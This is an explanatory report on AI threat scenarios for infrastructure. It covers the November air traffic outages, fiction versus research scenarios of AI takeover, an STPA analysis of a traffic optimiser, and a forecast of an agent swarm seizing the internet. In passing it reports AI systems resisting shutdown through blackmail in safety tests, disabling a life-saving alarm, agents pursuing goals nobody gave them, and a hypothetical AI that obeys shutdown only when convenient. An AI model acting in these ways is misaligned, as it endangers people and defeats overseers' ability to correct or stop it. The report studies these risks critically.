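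| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that works in training and fails in new situations | Hugging Face | A fix that worked until Microsoft's newer servers came under heavy load |
| Model and behaviour drift | Alignment weakening gradually in use | Not listed | None reported |

The resemblances in the last column are superficial, because each indicator describes something an AI system does, and nobody has found an AI system behind any of these events. The November outages therefore give no reason to change IST's rating. They also show that the scheme can help judge how serious an AI system's behaviour is only after somebody has established that an AI system was involved.

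The Level 2 rating is debatable. IST says the behaviour appeared in deployment, although all three sets of incidents began in tests. On the other hand, IST's description of Level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, and IST found three in the most serious case at AISI. Level 2 is reasonable if Level 4 also requires widespread incidents and measurable harm, as the description suggests, but it is too low if meeting any one of these criteria is enough.

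### What investigators could not see at the time

It took hours to trace the trouble to El Dorado, with help from an FAA employee. Cisco reported that L3Harris's delay in noticing the instability had prolonged the disruption, and Duffy said the contractor lacked adequate equipment to monitor its own network. Monitoring was also weak in the 2009 failure, when a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers did not work. Microsoft took three hours to realise that its main problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic.

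Access to the records was also in dispute. Duffy told the Senate that he could not get the logs of the failed installation from L3Harris "because they own it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris says FAA officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Bedford said in December that the FAA had still been unable to interview the technician.

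These gaps make the early denials less informative. On 14 November Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", but the FAA then had little evidence about the cause at all. The case that AI did not cause the outages became much stronger once investigators could describe an ordinary sequence of events that fitted both the failure and the repair.

Even so, the flood of traffic could not have ruled out AI as the cause. Suppose L3Harris had given the Arkansas job to an AI agent, which ran into the same hidden fault and forced the installation through. The 17 centres would have lost the same radio links and radar feeds, and blocking the same two sites would have restored them. AI would have caused the ground stop without any collusion. To distinguish that case from what actually happened, investigators would have needed a record of who or what entered the commands, such as the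 separate logs of AI actions that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend.

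## How researchers separate threat scenarios from fiction, and why the scenarios are discussed

When Mullin repeated his contact's guess about superintelligence, many of his viewers already knew the story from films, which have shown computers taking over the world for more than 50 years. Researchers who study AI and infrastructure also have to contend with these films, because sceptics often dismiss their scenarios as science fiction.

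### What fiction adds

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has built a similar computer. The two machines demand a link, and when their governments cut it, they launch missiles until the governments give in. They then rule by threat, in order to carry out their instruction to prevent war.

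Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) is closer to civil infrastructure. Satellites join the world's telephone systems into one network, which becomes conscious and makes every telephone ring at once. By the time engineers decide to shut down the satellites, the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its robots then fight the survivors for decades.

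Stories like these usually add malice, a single moment of awakening and a long war. All three make a better plot, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias" towards such scenarios.

Researchers leave malice out of their scenarios because a system can hurt people without it. Stephen Hawking gave the example of an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Researchers instead attribute the harm to a goal the system learned in training or an incentive set by its operator. *Colossus* is unusual among films in doing the same.

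Researchers leave out fiction's moment of awakening because awareness would not give a system any new powers. A traffic signal program that became conscious would still control only signals. Researchers look instead at how much authority people have handed over and how capable the systems have become, both of which change gradually. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* calls *Terminator*-style rebellions among the least likely scenarios. The Center considers it far more likely that people will hand over decisions bit by bit because AI is convenient, profitable or too complex to supervise closely.

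A long war between humans and AI systems is unlikely because the two sides would have to stay evenly matched for years. Some scholars expect a real takeover attempt to succeed or fail quickly. In scenarios of gradual takeover, there is no war because people give up control voluntarily.

AI developers also avoid the language of fiction. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised people who had warned about AI in terms reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. The blogger thezvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur. A sober tone is a poor test of whether a scenario is realistic, because the scenario can still leave out a crucial step.

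### Five criteria for a serious scenario

Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, says that people can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates", meaning the premises they start from. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes him on a forecast by Amodei, but his complaint applies to any threat scenario. A serious one should meet five criteria:

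1. It states what the AI systems can do and which equipment they can reach.
2. It gives a cause for every step from the starting point to the harm.
3. It derives the systems' motive from their training or from what their operators reward.
4. It explains why interlocks, manual control and other safeguards fail.
5. It names observations that would count against it.

The fifth criterion answers an objection that deBoer raised before 2025 in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. He argued that nobody had defined "runaway AI" clearly enough to say when it had happened, so no prediction about it could turn out wrong.

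The table applies the criteria to a film plot, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise and the fictional cascade published on Schneier on Security. The scores are judgements, and another reader might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Criterion | *The Terminator* | RAND's exercise | Schneier cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and access | Partly: Skynet runs the defences, but its intelligence has no explanation | Yes, as assumptions | Yes: agents rent servers and cut off power without approval |
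| Complete causal path | No: machines somehow build an army after a nuclear war | No: agents are already loose when play begins | Partly: the link from computing to blackouts is weak |
| Motive | Partly: Skynet wants to survive, but only once it has awoken | No: nobody knows the agents' goals | Yes: each agent does what its owner wants |
| Failure of safeguards | No | Partly: officials have no list of what to disconnect | Partly: staff could have overridden some agents |
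| Observations against it | No | Partly: it has a date, but RAND did not offer it as a forecast | Partly: each link can be checked, but the essay says the details are open to dispute |

The Schneier cascade does best, although its publisher presents it as fiction. RAND's exercise does only a little better than the film, but it is still useful because officials can practise for a crisis without knowing how it began.

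A scenario can meet all five criteria and still be very unlikely. Meeting the criteria means only that people can argue about the scenario productively, because they can see which step they disagree on.

### Finding the missing steps: a traffic example

Safety engineers can work out such steps using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when no part breaks. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues applied STPA to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). They chose it partly because engineers already use it for systems that include people, who can also be hard to understand and sometimes deceive those in charge. They compare controlling a very capable AI to a chief executive's task of controlling an organisation that collectively knows far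 more than she does.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. She then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. After that, she looks for unsafe control actions and works out what could cause each one.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when needed, take it when not needed, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because people and machines work at such different speeds.

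Suppose a city uses an optimiser, a program that retimes traffic signals every few minutes to minimise the average delay that its road detectors measure. One hot evening the utility runs short of electricity and cuts power to one district at a time, for an hour each. In the district without power, the signals flash red on battery backup, and the junctions handle far fewer cars. The loss to prevent is a death in a delayed ambulance, and the hazard is a blocked road to the hospital.

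The optimiser can reduce the hazard by holding traffic back with longer red lights at the edge of the dark district. An engineer in the traffic centre can also switch the optimiser off and run a fixed timing plan. Either action can be unsafe in any of the four ways.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Optimiser: hold traffic back | Engineer: switch to the fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | It reads silent detectors as empty roads and sends more cars in | She sees the average delay falling and leaves the optimiser on |
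| Taken when not needed | It mistakes a broken data link for a power cut and holds cars outside a district that is working normally | She switches the whole city over when only one district is dark |
| Taken at the wrong time | It starts ten minutes late, when the queue has reached the hospital | She acts only after an ambulance crew telephones |
| Kept up for the wrong time | It stops after 30 minutes, with half an hour of the power cut left | She turns the optimiser back on before the detectors are working |

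If 20 more cars a minute enter the district than leave it, a ten-minute delay adds 200 cars to the queue. At seven metres each, the added cars fill two lanes for 700 metres.

In the final step, the analyst finds that the two failures in the first row have the same cause. Detectors without power report no cars, and the optimiser treats those roads as clear. The worst queues in the city therefore disappear from the average, so the engineer's screen shows an improvement. All the equipment is working as designed. The conflict monitors don't react because no junction is showing conflicting greens.

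The remedies are inexpensive. Programmers can make the optimiser treat a road as unknown, instead of empty, when its detector stops reporting, and the utility can send the traffic centre its schedule of power cuts. The city can also test the scenario by running the optimiser in a simulation with one district's detectors switched off. If the optimiser holds traffic back correctly, the result counts against the scenario, as the fifth criterion requires.

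STPA is less helpful for analysing deliberate coordination. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple arrangement in which a person controls a system that contains AI. They left out AI controllers like the optimiser, and collusion between agents in separate systems. To include collusion, an analyst would have to draw the city, the utility and the robotaxi company as one control structure, with every channel through which their agents could influence one another.

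The method also provides little evidence about motive. One entry in Barrett and colleagues' analysis is an AI system with its own goals that obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals. The entry describes what would happen if such a system existed, but the researchers did not try to establish whether training would produce one. They add that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every path to loss of control.

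### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow down, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that in another 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control), which he thought might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

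By the five criteria, the forecast is strongest on motive, because it starts from something agents really did. It is much weaker on capability and causal path. Amodei expects abilities to grow quickly because AI now helps build its successors, but he does not say which abilities a takeover would need or how far today's agents are from having them. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to imagine. She would first ask what "take over" means in practice.

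Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, says an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines, whereas AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. The supplier of a commercial model can see the agents and cut them off, and even with a freely available model, someone has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet. The leash would be weaker if the agents could steal computing power or earn the money to rent it.

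Other specialists defended a more modest claim. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. This is easier to believe because one supplier's mistake disrupted hospitals and airlines in July 2024. But keeping control of many computers while their owners try to recover them is far harder than disrupting them for a few days.

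The period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027. If no attack comes by then, his forecast could still be right, because he predicted only what a swarm could be capable of, and a capable swarm may have had nothing to set it off. A better test would be a large simulated network defended by people, in which researchers measured how many machines the agents could keep control of and for how long.

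Gulf News describes attacks on power grids, water and transport as a possible result of agents taking over the internet. Where operators keep their controls separate from the internet, the agents would need a further step to command pumps and breakers. Robotaxis would be more exposed, because they depend on a connection to their company.

### How experts rank multi-agent risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

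One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which covered conflict and collusion between AI systems as well as cascading failures. The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among these, nor among the five that experts most often named as a top concern. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical measures against it. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

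Small changes in opinion could reorder the five most severe risks, which all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The order also matters less because the categories overlap. An expert worried about agents jointly attacking a power grid could have put that under cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

The scale suits global disasters better than short disruptions in one city. It lists a brief failure of traffic control as an example of negligible infrastructure damage, but it rates any event that kills between 1 and 99 people as "substantial". A brief traffic failure that kills one patient in an ambulance would therefore rate as negligible for infrastructure damage and substantial for deaths.

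The surveyed experts judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. The survey grouped utilities with transport and shops, so it cannot show how the experts would have rated a power company.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Respondents might have ranked multi-agent risks higher after the attack on Hugging Face, but the survey ended eight months before it.

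### Why people discuss the scenarios

The best reason to discuss such scenarios is how much harm they could do. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, if an event would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which would justify a good deal of preparation. The same calculation can justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough, so its value depends on how well the probability estimate is supported.

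Cities also depend on a few services that fail together. A power cut, whatever its cause, soon stops water pumps, signals and telephones. In a June 2026 policy essay, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, had created the potential to disrupt critical infrastructure and the financial sector.

Planning has to come before the crisis. RAND's players lacked a list of vulnerable equipment, and nobody can draw one up in an afternoon while that equipment is under attack.

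A concrete story also helps people who will never read a hazard analysis. Most of them can picture an ambulance stuck behind stalled cars more easily than "loss of control", and can ask their city council how it would respond. But adding details makes a story feel more likely while lowering its actual probability.

Developers may also have commercial reasons to discuss these scenarios. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can take a warning that a product may soon be able to seize the internet as evidence that the product is powerful. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite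 accusations of hype, and he has committed the company to admitting outside evaluators. He also writes that developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Trump also said that whoever wins AI wins, which gives him a reason to play down any danger that would slow American companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

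News outlets gain readers from these scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* explains the forecast using *Terminator* and *Dune*. Its headline quotes Amodei without the words "it is my worry that", which appear only in the article. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* asks in its headline whether autonomous bots could bring critical systems crashing down, but later reports that investigators had traced the November outages to ordinary technical problems.

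These interests are a reason to check a scenario's missing steps more carefully, particularly when the person describing it would gain from being believed, but they don't show that the scenario is wrong.

### Which criticisms have held up

Critics often object that the scenarios depend on abilities nobody has demonstrated. According to deBoer, a takeover by superintelligent AI would require AI to start improving itself, become superintelligent, acquire intentions and then want to destroy humanity. He found no good evidence for any of these four developments.

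Events in 2026 weakened part of this. Amodei says that self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, though he is a developer describing his own field. In the Hugging Face attack, agents organised themselves around an aim that nobody had given them, which is at least close to having intentions. The Center for Humane Technology also cites safety tests. In one, Anthropic's Claude blackmailed an engineer in up to 96 per cent of trials to avoid being shut down. In another, a model switched off an alarm that would have saved a person's life. These tests show what models can do under pressure, but nobody was in danger, and the Center calls the alarm case contrived.

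There is still no evidence of superintelligent AI or of AI that aims to destroy humanity. Most infrastructure scenarios require neither, so deBoer's argument is stronger against the films than against a scenario such as citywide gridlock. A narrower version of the criticism still holds as of 2026, because no AI agent is known to have taken control of a city's traffic signals, power or water and used them to hurt people.

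Critics also say that the scenarios distract from ordinary failures, and the November outages support this criticism. A badly installed router stopped flights across the United States while a cabinet secretary talked about superintelligence on television. The usual reply is that the same precautions work against both, which is true of manual pumps, separate networks and spare radios, but not of every precaution. A small water company that pays for software to detect collusion between AI agents has less money to replace old valves, even though a valve failure is more likely than collusion.

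The last criticism is that talk of rogue AI gives people an excuse. A company whose agents attack somebody would rather say that the AI went rogue than admit that it left the test environment open. Alberto thinks this distinction doesn't affect whether the industry should be worried, since the attacks were real either way. But it matters to anyone deciding who should pay for the damage or what to repair first. Mullin's theory could have done similar harm if it had led investigators to look for a rogue program instead of a router.

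The events of 2026 did not weaken this criticism. However, refusing to consider AI can also be an excuse. A utility whose agent had cut off service to a hospital might prefer to blame a faulty switch, and an investigator who had dismissed such scenarios as science fiction might not check the agent's logs.
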